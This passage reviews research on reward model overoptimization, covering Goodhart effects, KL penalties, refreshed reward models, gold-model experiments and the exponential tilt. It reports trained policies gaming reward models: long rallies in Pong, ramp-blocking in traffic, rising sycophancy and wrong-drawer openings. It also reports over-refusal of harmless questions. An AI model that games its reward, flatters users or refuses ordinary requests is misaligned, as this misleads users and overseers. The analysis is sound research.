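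In model insufficiency, a simplified relationship fits well in the observed region but badly elsewhere. An example from machine learning is a curve fitted with too few terms, because the missing ones are small in the observed region. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the intended reward for an answer L hundred words long is L − L²/10, which rises up to 500 words and then falls. If all the labelled answers have between 100 and 200 words, the straight line 0.2 + 0.7L is never off by more than 0.03 in that range. It also ranks every pair of those answers correctly, so its held-out accuracy is 100%. But at 500 words the line gives 3.7 when the intended reward is 2.5, and at 1,000 words it gives 7.2 when the intended reward is 0. A policy that follows the line will keep lengthening its answers, which improves them up to 500 words and makes them worse after that.

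In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They add that a proxy may also leave out a relevant feature, and optimization can then sacrifice that feature without lowering the score.

A change in regime is different because the learned relationship may be exactly right where the data lie but not hold elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Refusals by language models may follow this pattern, since refusing is the right response to a request for dangerous help but not to an ordinary question. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer questions such as what health benefits yogurt has. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals,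 while a second reward model, not used in training, penalized them. This conflict did not arise on a set of harmful prompts. However, the second reward model is not a human judge, and a disagreement between two reward models can't show whether the first was already wrong about such refusals before the policy made them common.

### Low error and high regret

Regret is the intended reward of the best available policy minus that of the trained policy. A reward model is useful only if it leads to low regret, but its training loss does not measure regret. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". In the summary by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), distribution shift allows a reward model with a small training error to produce a policy with large regret.

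Huang and colleagues construct a small case in which this happens. With 1,000 comparisons, it has these four answers to a single prompt:

| Answer | Initial probability | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Worthless but rare | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Worthless and common | 0.499 | 0 |

Training can produce one of two reward functions, the correct one or one that swaps the values of the two rare answers. The chance that neither rare answer appears in the 1,000 comparisons is about 13.5%, and in that case both functions fit the data equally well. If training produces the wrong one, a policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives the rare worthless answer. Its intended reward is 0, compared with 0.25 for the initial policy and 1 for the best, so its regret is 1. Collecting more data does not rule out such cases, because the same construction works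 for any number of comparisons if the two answers are rare enough.

Huang and colleagues use the case to separate two possible faults, one in the data and one in the algorithm. No algorithm could learn from the data which rare answer is excellent. But the data do show that the safe answer is decent, and an algorithm that discounted scores without evidence behind them would choose it. Some of the harm therefore comes from the optimizer, which gives unsupported scores as much weight as supported ones.

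A penalty on policy change can build in that distrust, but a KL penalty does so weakly. In this example, with τ at or below about 0.07, a policy trained on the wrong reward function gives the rare worthless answer at least about half the time. A stronger penalty avoids this here, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no strength of KL penalty works well. If scores run from 0 to 1, a KL penalty with τ = 0.1 can let an output become up to exp(10), or about 22,000, times as common. A chi-squared penalty of the same strength limits this to roughly 11 times, up to a constant factor. In the table of the rare mistake, the chi-squared divergence grows almost tenfold between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.25, where the intended reward starts to fall, while the KL divergence grows by little more than half.

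*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves what can be guaranteed when a policy stays close to a base policy. It calls a proxy r-correlated if the proxy has a positive correlation r with the intended reward on the base policy's behaviour. It defines reward hacking as optimizing a policy for such a proxy and getting less intended reward than the base policy earns. In one example, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of traffic in a simulator. Average speed correlates with short journeys when cars drive in the usual way. But a policy optimized for average speed blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves fast while the cars on the ramps never arrive. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation measured on ordinary driving did not account for it.

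Their theorem measures each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy:

intended gain ≥ (1/r) · [learned gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

In the table of the rare mistake, the correlation r is 0.988 on the initial policy's outputs, which most developers would consider excellent. At τ = 0.5, the theorem guarantees that the intended reward rises by at least 0.83 points, and it actually rises by 0.91. At τ = 0.161, with the same correlation, the theorem guarantees only that the intended reward falls by no more than about 1 point, and it does fall by about that much.

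The guarantee is that a policy has beaten the base policy if its right-hand side is above zero, but it does not ensure that any policy will do so. Developers can't calculate the right-hand side without an estimate of r, which requires some knowledge of the intended reward. Staying close to the base policy also preserves any errors the reward model already had on common outputs, since the covariance measures only the change.

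For systems that act over many steps, the divergence has to account for the situations the policy reaches as well as the actions it chooses. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward overweighted the cost of insulin. The trained policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step, but the patients' typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum intended reward.

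### Refitting the reward model to the current policy

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues treat overoptimization as a statistical estimation problem. They argue that a reward model fitted to the first policy's outputs is an inconsistent estimate of the one that later policies need, meaning that it would not converge to that model even with unlimited data from the first policy.

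In the answer-length example, the best straight line rises by 0.7 points per hundred words for answers of 100 to 200 words, but falls by 0.3 points per hundred words for answers of 600 to 700 words. A million more labels on short answers would make the estimate of the first slope more precise but would not bring it closer to the second. This argument depends on the reward model being misspecified, meaning that no setting of its weights reproduces the intended reward everywhere. If some setting did, it would be the best fit for both the early and the late policy. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the network generally cannot represent human preferences.

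Their remedy, importance weighting, needs no new labels. Each old comparison counts in proportion to how much likelier the current policy is to produce its two answers:

weight = w(preferred answer) × w(rejected answer)

The weighted loss, averaged over the old data, equals the ordinary loss on comparisons from the current policy. If the labelled data in the length example also included a few long answers, those would dominate the fit once the policy wrote answers of that length.

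Reweighting can make the result depend heavily on a handful of comparisons. If the policy produces the rare type from the earlier table half the time, about 2 comparisons in 1,000 would carry two thirds of the total weight. Ackermann and colleagues' upper bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight. If the data contain no outputs of the relevant kind, as with the two rare answers, there is nothing to reweight. The method also doesn't correct labels, so a mistaken approval of the hovering robot hand would count for more as hovering became common.

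The first test of the method was a toy problem in which an action is a pair of numbers, the intended reward is a wavy surface, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The reward model's accuracy dropped quickly as the policy changed, and the intended reward rose and then fell. Refitting the reward model with importance weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds.

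They then trained language models to summarize posts and answer short requests. A large reward model judged the outputs in place of human evaluators, and the table gives the percentage it rated above the reference answers.

| Task | Policy model | Standard method | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
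| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, supplied both the labels and the final judgments, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

These gains are weaker evidence for importance weighting than they appear. To keep the weights from varying wildly, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also changed the KL penalty after each round to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a separate single-run comparison, the standard method won 59.6% of the time, and the full method with two rounds won 68.6%. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward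 model gave 67.5%, which was most of the improvement. A third round of the full method raised its win rate to 71.7%. Flattening the weights less, with powers up to 0.03, showed no consistent benefit.

Further training against the original reward model from a new reference point improved the later policy's outputs by about 8 percentage points. This fits poorly with a simple distribution-shift explanation, because if that reward model had already been badly wrong about those outputs, the extra training should have made them worse. In this experiment, the standard method seems to have stopped well short of the region where the original reward model fails. The toy problem, with unflattened weights and a very small network, does show the failure that the theory describes.

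### How the optimizer finds the errors

Distribution shift causes harm only when the reward model wrongly scores the outputs that become more common. If it had scored the rare type correctly, the policy could have made that type 500 times as common with no increase in error. Gao and colleagues observe that some changes to a policy raise its KL divergence without raising either the learned or the intended reward, while a small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. KL divergence limits how much damage a change can do, but the actual damage depends on which outputs the change makes more common.

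Even large errors on new outputs can be harmless. If a reward model halved every true difference in reward, its errors would grow as the policy improved, but it would still rank all outputs correctly, and optimizing against it would lead to the right policy.

Training moves the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores highly, rather than at random. Imagine 1,000 equally common types of output, of which the reward model overrates one by 5 points and correctly scores the rest at 0. If half of the policy's probability moves to a type chosen at random, the expected average error stays at 0.005, because the chance of choosing the overrated type is only one in a thousand. If half moves instead to the type with the highest score, which is the overrated one, the average error rises to about 2.5, even though the policy ends up equally far from the initial one in both cases.

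The same bias appears in the first small step of optimization. With a strong KL penalty, w is close to 1 plus the output's score relative to the average, divided by τ. The change in average error is then approximately

Cov₀(learned reward, e) / τ = [Var₀(e) + Cov₀(intended reward, e)] / τ

The variance of the errors can't be negative, so it always pushes the average error up. The second term can offset this only when the reward model tends to underrate good outputs and overrate bad ones, as the model that halves every difference does. When errors are unrelated to quality, optimization selects for overestimates from the first step.

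Misgeneralization therefore explains why the reward model is wrong about certain outputs, and selection on its scores explains why those outputs come to dominate the policy's outputs. This selection is gaming only in the weak sense.

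## Experiments with frozen, refreshed and synthetic reward models

If a reward model fails because it never saw the policy's later behaviour, labelling that behaviour should prevent the failure, and withholding the labels should cause it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested what later labels contribute by gathering every comparison at the start of training. In the Atari game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

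A program with access to the game score supplied the labels, so evaluators' mistakes cannot explain the result. Christiano and colleagues did not analyse why the reward model failed, but a possible reason is that the early clips showed hardly any points being won. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so comparisons between its clips can teach a reward model that losing a point is bad, but they contain little information about winning one.

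### A finished reward model and a new agent

The Pong reward model had seen only beginners' play, whereas *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested reward models that had already worked. The researchers first trained agents on nine Atari games with an online reward model, which learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. The agents started by learning from an expert's recorded games. The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

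In none of the nine games did a new agent trained with a finished reward model do significantly better than agents trained online, although never having to learn from the crude early versions should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse, and its predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

Wrong labels are an unlikely cause here too. The frozen reward models almost certainly came from the experiments with program-generated labels, because only those had several runs to choose the best from. Ibarz and colleagues point to timing instead. The learned reward generally matched the game score well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over the 25 steps of a single clip. A label covers a whole clip and doesn't identify the moment that earned the points. For example, if the reward model rewards approaching a treasure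 as well as capturing it, an agent can collect reward by approaching it repeatedly.

The same reward model therefore worked for one policy and failed for another. During the first run, the labelled clips came from the first agent as it trained, so any exploit that became common soon appeared in them. The second agent learned by a different route, and nobody labelled its behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score fall while the predicted reward rose during online training too, especially when they added errors to the labels, but these episodes were temporary. They found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

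Later work found the same contrast in a language model. *Cooper* (2025), a paper on mathematics training, compares a static reward model with one that was updated as the policy changed. The paper reports that the policy trained with the static reward model collapsed around step 120. Its test accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52%, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated reward model, training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. The updates prevented the collapse but barely raised peak accuracy, so stopping the static run before the collapse would have given almost the same accuracy.

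*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes agents trained against frozen reward models in small simulated environments. The frozen model was sufficient where it already captured the true reward. In an environment called Absent Supervisor, it did not capture the true reward, and the agent exploited it until performance collapsed. The reward model learned from an observed reward that included a bonus for the unwanted behaviour. Without an additional safeguard, a reward model that kept learning would have learned this bonus, so fresh data helps only if it is more accurate than the reward model it corrects.

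### A gold model in place of people

Atari games have a score that shows when the learned reward has gone wrong, but written answers don't. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model, in place of human evaluators. In each pair of answers, it always labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

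In most experiments the policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and each proxy learned from 90,000 comparisons. The researchers set the initial policy's average gold score to 0. They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that two short formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

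The constants α and β differ between methods and can change with the proxy. Roughly, α determines how quickly optimization helps at first, and β determines how strongly its harm grows. Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives the position and height of the peak.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
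| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Best-of-n sampling thus loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. These reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In separate runs, adding one raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping training early. The researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings.

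### Better reward models

With the policy and optimizer held constant, larger proxies gave better results. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small change in β can greatly change the peak gold score. With invented values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the score peaks at 0.74, at a KL divergence of 55. Lowering β to 0.08 raises the peak to 1.25 and moves it to a divergence of about 245.

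*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested how size affects a newer kind of reward model, a language model that reads two answers and names the better one. These judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a judge with 32 billion served as the gold model. The policies wrote stories and supplied new pairs of them throughout training, while the judges stayed frozen. Each size came in two versions, one that gave its verdict immediately and one that reasoned in writing first.

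The researchers rated the policies with the Elo system from chess, in which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. With judges that gave immediate verdicts, a 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 1467 over its five best snapshots when the judge had 4 billion parameters, 1513 when it had 8 billion and 1630 when it had 14 billion. With reasoning judges, the rating was 1488 for the 8-billion-parameter judge and only 1437 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The advantage that Gao and colleagues found for larger reward models therefore reappeared clearly with immediate verdicts but less regularly with reasoning judges.

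At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but the immediate-verdict judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning judge worked better as a reward model partway through training, at 79.2% accuracy, than later, at 82.3%. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the results can't establish that reasoning itself caused the lower peaks. But they show that accuracy and usefulness are still only weakly linked in newer reward models.

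More data also helped Gao and colleagues' proxies, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's labels barely better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and training once on 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686. Training four times on the same 2,000 made little difference, giving 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655.

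Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed that the highest achievable gold score grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They treat the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of n such draws is on average about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data cannot identify anything better than the best of those. A second limit, √(2 · KL), comes from the permitted change in the policy, measured by KL divergence. The lower limit applies, so the allowed KL divergence should grow only about as fast as log M.

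Tests of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). Best-of-n sampling chose from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, log M explained 99.0% and M itself 57.1%. Tests on the two larger proxies also favoured √(log M) over log M, though the difference in fit was small. Under either fit, the peak gold score rises slowly as comparisons are added. Increasing them 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

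The theorem limits the gain but does not predict a decline. The proxy in its proof scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the data, so an answer without evidence gets an average score. Optimizing such a proxy cannot lower the expected gold reward. Scarce data alone therefore explains why the gold score stops rising, but for it to fall, the reward model must also give high scores that its data do not justify.

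### Overoptimization without training a policy

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score also rose and then fell under best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The same policy had generated the answers in the proxy's training data.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy of 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it selected a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The policy was no more inclined to write about tornadoes than before. A larger sample merely contained an answer that the proxy badly overrated. (Single questions give a bumpier picture than the averages, and the gold score for this one later recovered.)

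Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning look very different when plotted against KL divergence. In best-of-n, divergence grows roughly with log n, while in reinforcement learning without a penalty it grows approximately with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning therefore needs far more divergence both to improve the answers and to make them worse. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between the two scores but later reached a higher peak gold score.

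This comparison is evidence against a large contribution from the policy. If training had taught the policy to exploit the proxy in ways that selection alone could not, its gold score should have peaked lower than that of best-of-n sampling. For these models, selecting outputs that an imperfect reward model scored highly was enough to produce overoptimization.

### Larger policies

If overoptimization results from a policy's skill at gaming the reward model, a more capable policy should overoptimize faster. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimizing each against proxy reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to peak considerably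 earlier. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both policies.

Two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, and Raychev and colleagues' results complicate it. They trained policies of four sizes against a judge with 4 billion parameters. With the reasoning judge, the two smallest policies (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) reached their highest gold rating at around step 460, near the end of the run. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With the immediate-verdict judge, larger policies earned higher ratings.

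The largest policy peaked early in training steps, but perhaps not in KL divergence. It may have changed more in 130 steps than the smaller ones did in 300, in which case the two studies need not conflict. It also reached the highest peak of the four. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they add that they can't identify a mechanism from their curves. Swapping the reasoning judge for the other version removed the early decline at the same policy size, so size alone can't explain it.

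### Fresh labels in rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of pausing at intervals to retrain the reward model on the current policy's answers. Suppose k rounds together cover a distance d, so that each covers d/k. One round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and all k together give

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single round is βd log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a single round that stops at its peak, d = 7.4, gives 0.74. Splitting the same distance into two rounds gives 1.25, and four rounds give 1.76. Relabelling does not change the α term, so it does not reduce the errors that term represents, which Gao and colleagues associate with ordinary noise in the reward model.

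The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Taken literally, it implies that with k rounds the policy could travel k times as far before its reward peaked, and that the peak would be k times as high, with no limit as k grows. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down once the rounds became too short, but did not test where.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. Each round used preferences on 1,000 instructions, followed by 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and became negative. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the initial model kept positive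 gold scores even at high divergence. Improvement slowed after the third round, and slight overoptimization remained in every variant they tried.

One variant isolates the effect of the changed inputs particularly well. Its reward model learned only from the newest comparisons, and the policy restarted from the initial model each round. The fourth reward model therefore had the same size and amount of data as the first, and its policy had the same starting point. The main difference was that the fourth model's training answers came from an optimized policy. With this model, the collapse at high divergence disappeared. This is strong evidence that the first reward model failed because its training data lacked such answers, although this variant had only four runs where the others had eight. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked even better, but part of that improvement may come from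 having four times as much data by the fourth round.

The policy used to start each round also mattered. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, performance did not recover after overoptimization in the second round, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A comparable series that restarted the policy improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's outputs becoming less varied during prolonged training. If a policy produces almost the same answers every time, a better reward model has few good alternatives to reinforce.

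These results fit Gao and colleagues' formula poorly. The formula adds up the distances the policy moves in each round, which works only if each round continues from the last policy, and that arrangement did worst. The results don't quite refute the formula, because Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the full 6,000 steps, whereas the formula divides one training run into shorter stages. But the arrangement that worked best succeeded because of better reward models, and its policy did not move further from its starting point in stages.

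New labels can also fail to help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) identified the behaviours that a policy trained for clinical counselling and creative writing had learned to exploit, and retrained the reward model on them, but reward hacking continued. The reward model's test accuracy was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after. These figures can't show whether the reward model learned too little from the new examples or the policy found other weaknesses, and either may have happened. Wang and colleagues' broader hypothesis is that a reward model and a policy trained in alternation may come to share blind spots. Wolf and colleagues' first three rounds suggest otherwise, since the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed.

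### When the gold model is wrong

A gold model's labels are correct by definition, so its mistakes count as improvements. In the riddle about holes and water, the answer selected at n = 30,000 was a pothole, described as a structural vulnerability that lets water in. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given the sponge.

Raychev and colleagues' gold model was trained on votes on stories posted to Reddit. It agreed with 79% of the votes on held-out pairs of human-written stories, but no human votes existed for the stories the policies wrote. In one setting with an immediate-verdict judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated snapshot opened with the same line. A reader who saw several of these stories would probably object to the repetition, but the gold model compared only two stories at a time. The researchers also used a different language model to compare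 stories from policies trained with the two versions of the judge. It chose the story from the immediate-verdict version in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

Errors that the gold model and the proxy share are the hardest to detect, because both scores rise together. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. Raychev and colleagues note that their gold model belongs to the same family as the judges and gives immediate verdicts, so the apparent advantage of judges that also give immediate verdicts may partly reflect preferences they share with the gold model.

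A gold model can also mislead in the other direction. It is itself a learned predictor, and an optimized policy's answers may be as unfamiliar to it as to the proxy, so a falling gold score could mean that the gold model has begun to underrate the answers. The Atari experiments avoid this ambiguity because the game computes its score by the same rule however strangely the agent plays. But a program that labels clips by their score doesn't make the kind of mistake people made when they watched the robot hand and thought it had grasped an object when it hadn't.

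## Errors that exist before training starts

Before training begins, a robot told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet sometimes opens the upper one instead. If the reward model scores this mistake almost as highly as a success, training will make the mistake more frequent. This is selection on error, in which optimization makes an outcome more common because the reward model overrates it. It can happen without the policy discovering an exploit or the reward model scoring outputs that only a later policy produces.

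### Quality and noise

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest case. In the calculation by Gao and colleagues, the learned reward is the intended reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. An output with learned reward s then has an expected intended reward of

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

The first bracket is the difference between the score and the average score. The fraction is the slope of the best straight line for predicting X from X + Z. This slope equals the covariance of X and X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z. Because Z is independent of X, the covariance is Var(X) and the variance of the sum is Var(X) + Var(Z).

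Suppose the intended reward has a variance of 3 and the error a variance of 1. An output that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be 3 points better than average and overrated by 1 point. One that scores 8 points above average is expected to be 6 points better and overrated by 2. On average, a quarter of the apparent gain is error, however hard the optimizer selects. Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately for errors that are not normally distributed, if they stay within a narrow range.

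These errors affect the initial policy's most typical outputs, so selection acts on them from the start. But the formula assumes they are random and unrelated to anything else about the output. Reward models also overrate whole categories of output, such as long or flattering answers, and predicting which categories will become more common requires a different calculation.

### The exponential tilt

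Under a KL penalty of strength τ, the best policy reweights the initial policy's outputs by exp(reward/τ). This reweighting is called the exponential tilt, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of it. Write π₀ for the initial policy and r for the learned reward. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Now define a tilted policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z₀

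where Z₀ is the initial policy's average value of exp(r/τ), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = τ log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + τ log Z₀

The KL divergence in J is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the outputs of π. Substituting for r makes π₀ cancel and leaves

J(π) = τ log Z₀ − τ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the initial policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The optimum changes the probabilities of outputs that the initial policy could already produce, but adds no new outputs.

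Outputs can be grouped into outcomes, such as success and failure. If p₀(c) is the initial share of outcome c, its share under the tilted policy is

p(c) = p₀(c) · M(c) / M

where M(c) is the initial policy's average of exp(r/τ) within that outcome, and M is the average over all outputs. Under weak optimization, τ is large and exp(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ, so

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all outputs) / τ]

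An outcome therefore becomes more likely if its mean reward is above the overall average, even if it scores no higher than the outcome the designers want.

The change in an outcome's share also depends on how common the outcome was before training. To a first approximation, the share of outcome c changes by p₀(c) · [1 − p₀(c)] times the gap between its mean reward and the mean reward of all other outcomes, divided by τ. With the same gap, an outcome that starts at 14% moves about 120 times as far as one that starts at 0.1%. Common errors therefore matter from the first steps, while rare ones may go unnoticed until optimization is strong.

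Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derived this rule for language models that endorse a user's false belief in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

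Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting responses to the labels. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, this gap equals the average log-odds that people prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. The average can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose an agreeing response wins 60% of comparisons against each of nine correcting responses but only 0.1% against a tenth. The average log-odds are then about −0.33, so the correcting responses have the higher mean reward. When the average is positive, a reward model that perfectly reproduces people's preferences will still make sycophancy worse, so the error is in the labels rather than in the reward model, where it lay in the robot experiments.

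### Reward models for robots

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) introduced a reward model that scores a robot's behaviour from video frames and a written instruction. They built it on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained it on more than a million recordings of robots and people. For expert demonstrations, the progress label rises steadily from the start to the end of the video.

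A program also adds comparisons to the training data without asking people for new preferences. It may label an expert's video as better than a failed attempt, or a video played forwards as better than one that runs partly backwards. It also pairs videos of different tasks, chooses one of the two instructions, and gives the video that belongs to the other instruction a progress label of zero, so that doing the wrong task correctly gets no credit. A model may get many of these comparisons right by recognizing the general kind of task, without learning which of several similar objects the instruction means.

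In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that rate a whole episode from 1 to 5. Their recordings showed mostly successes, so they created examples of failure by attaching different instructions to successful videos and by cutting videos short. In three simulated tasks, they found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on new episodes and the performance of policies trained with it. They concluded that this accuracy is an effective guide to training results.

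Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave its highest score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. Robometer seemed to solve this problem, because in their test on a real robot, training with it raised success from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues reported in *CRITICHACK* (October 2026) that Robometer had the same problem. They instructed a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The robot succeeded if it opened the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if it fell short of that and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. The simulator recorded every drawer's position, but the reward models received only images and the instruction.

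The initial policy had learned from demonstrations, without a learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run consisted of 5,040 episodes. The reward was the probability of success that Robometer, kept frozen, estimated at the last frame. Control runs instead used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

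| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs. The small rise in wrong-drawer failures under true completion was within the margin of error. With three further runs for each of these two rewards, wrong-drawer failures were 8.3 points higher under Robometer than under true completion, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Both groups used the same initial policy, task and algorithm, so the difference comes from the reward.

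The published recipe adds a reward for progress at each step and ends the episode once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer episodes, the estimate exceeded 0.6 in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of real successes.

### Working the rule

Robometer's mean score on the initial policy's episodes was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. The other failures made up 69% of all episodes, so they must have averaged about 0.18. In most of them the robot achieved little, and Robometer correctly gave them low scores.

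Successes and wrong-drawer failures both score far above 0.32, so the rule predicts that both will become more common. With τ = 2, for example, the first-order formula multiplies the share of successes by 1 + 0.32/2 = 1.16, raising it from 17% to 20%, and the share of wrong-drawer failures by 1 + 0.29/2 = 1.145, raising it from 14% to 16%. Other failures fall from 69% to 64%.

Robometer gave successes a slightly higher mean score than wrong-drawer failures (0.64 versus 0.61), but this did not prevent the problem. Even a mean of 0.40 for wrong-drawer failures would have been above the average for all episodes. As optimization removes the low-scoring failures, the average rises, and an outcome stops becoming more common once the average exceeds its own mean score. If every episode scored exactly the mean for its outcome, the tilt would raise wrong-drawer failures to 37% of episodes and successes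 to 59% before the small difference between their scores began to matter.

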